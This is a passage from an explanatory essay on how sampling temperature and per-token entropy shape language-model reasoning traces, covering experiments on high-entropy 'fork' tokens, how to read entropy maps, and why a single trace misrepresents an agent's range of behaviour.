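Lowering the temperature at high-entropy tokens reduced accuracy much more than lowering it at the other tokens. Raising it moderately at high-entropy tokens improved accuracy, while raising it at the other tokens led to much lower accuracy and could produce nonsense. Wang and colleagues conclude that high-entropy tokens benefit from even more randomness, which fits their role as forks.

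Much of this pattern follows from how temperature works. If two tokens split the probability 60/40, doubling the temperature changes the split only to 55/45. The effect can be far greater at a low-entropy position. If one token has a probability of 99.9% and a hundred others share the remaining 0.1% equally, a temperature of 2 raises the chance of drawing one of the hundred from 0.1% to 24%. Many low-entropy tokens are word endings and pieces of code or equations, so the text would quickly become incoherent. This would happen even if every high-entropy token were only a choice between synonyms.

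Lowering the temperature, by contrast, mainly affects high-entropy tokens, because the sampler already picks the top token almost every time at most low-entropy positions. Most of the variation is at high-entropy tokens, so lowering their temperature towards zero makes the whole response nearly greedy. Chatzi and colleagues note that language models often perform worse when they generate text deterministically. One possible reason is that a model that always picks the most probable connective can get stuck repeating itself.

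Synonyms alone can't explain why a higher temperature improves accuracy, so some variation at these positions must help. If the tokens were mostly choices between a better and a worse method, the effect of temperature would depend on which method the model preferred. Suppose one method succeeds 90% of the time and the other 30%, and the model gives its preferred method a probability of 60%. If it prefers the better method, it succeeds 66% of the time with sampling and 90% if it always takes its first choice, so a lower temperature helps. If it prefers the worse method, the rates are 54% and 30%, and a lower temperature hurts. A well-trained model should usually prefer the better method. On the simplest account of these tokens as decisions, accuracy should therefore rise at low temperatures, but it drops.

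The experiment also changes the temperature at a fifth of all tokens at once. The benefit could come from one high-entropy token in ten, or from many small effects combined. The experiment therefore shows that the reasoning can tolerate variation at these positions and sometimes benefit from it, but not that each position is a decision. A more informative test would first resample to find which high-entropy tokens affect the answer, then compare changing the temperature only at those tokens with changing it only at an equal number of the other high-entropy tokens, matched for entropy.

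### Reading a map of entropy

Some tools colour each token of a trace by its entropy. Readers can interpret such a map only if they know that the entropies come from the model that wrote the trace, with the same prompt and temperature. Entropies from a different model would measure that model's uncertainty about the text.

When entropy is low, sampling has little influence on which token is chosen. The chance of drawing anything but the most probable token is at most the entropy in nats. So if every token in a passage was the most probable one, the chance that a rerun from the start of the passage would differ is at most the sum of the entropies. For 50 such tokens, each with an entropy of 0.001, a rerun would reproduce the passage word for word at least 95% of the time. The repeated steps could still be wrong, since models also make confident errors.

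High entropy at a token means that the activations before it had not determined which token would appear. A reader can't infer from this that the model was unsure of the solution, that another token would have changed the answer, or that a decision took place there. An explanation that follows the token is not good evidence of why it appeared either, because the model would also have continued from a different token.

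The entropy map is still useful for choosing where to resample. A reader could start with the high-entropy tokens near an important step and test the probable alternatives. If one leads to a different outcome, the model's behaviour also includes what it would do on that branch.

This matters most when a model can take actions. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer support agent that responds to the same message by asking a question in one run, checking the account in another and recommending escalation to a human in a third. A reviewer who reads only the third trace might conclude that the agent escalates such cases. If the sampler picked escalation with 60% probability, the agent would do something else in two runs out of five.
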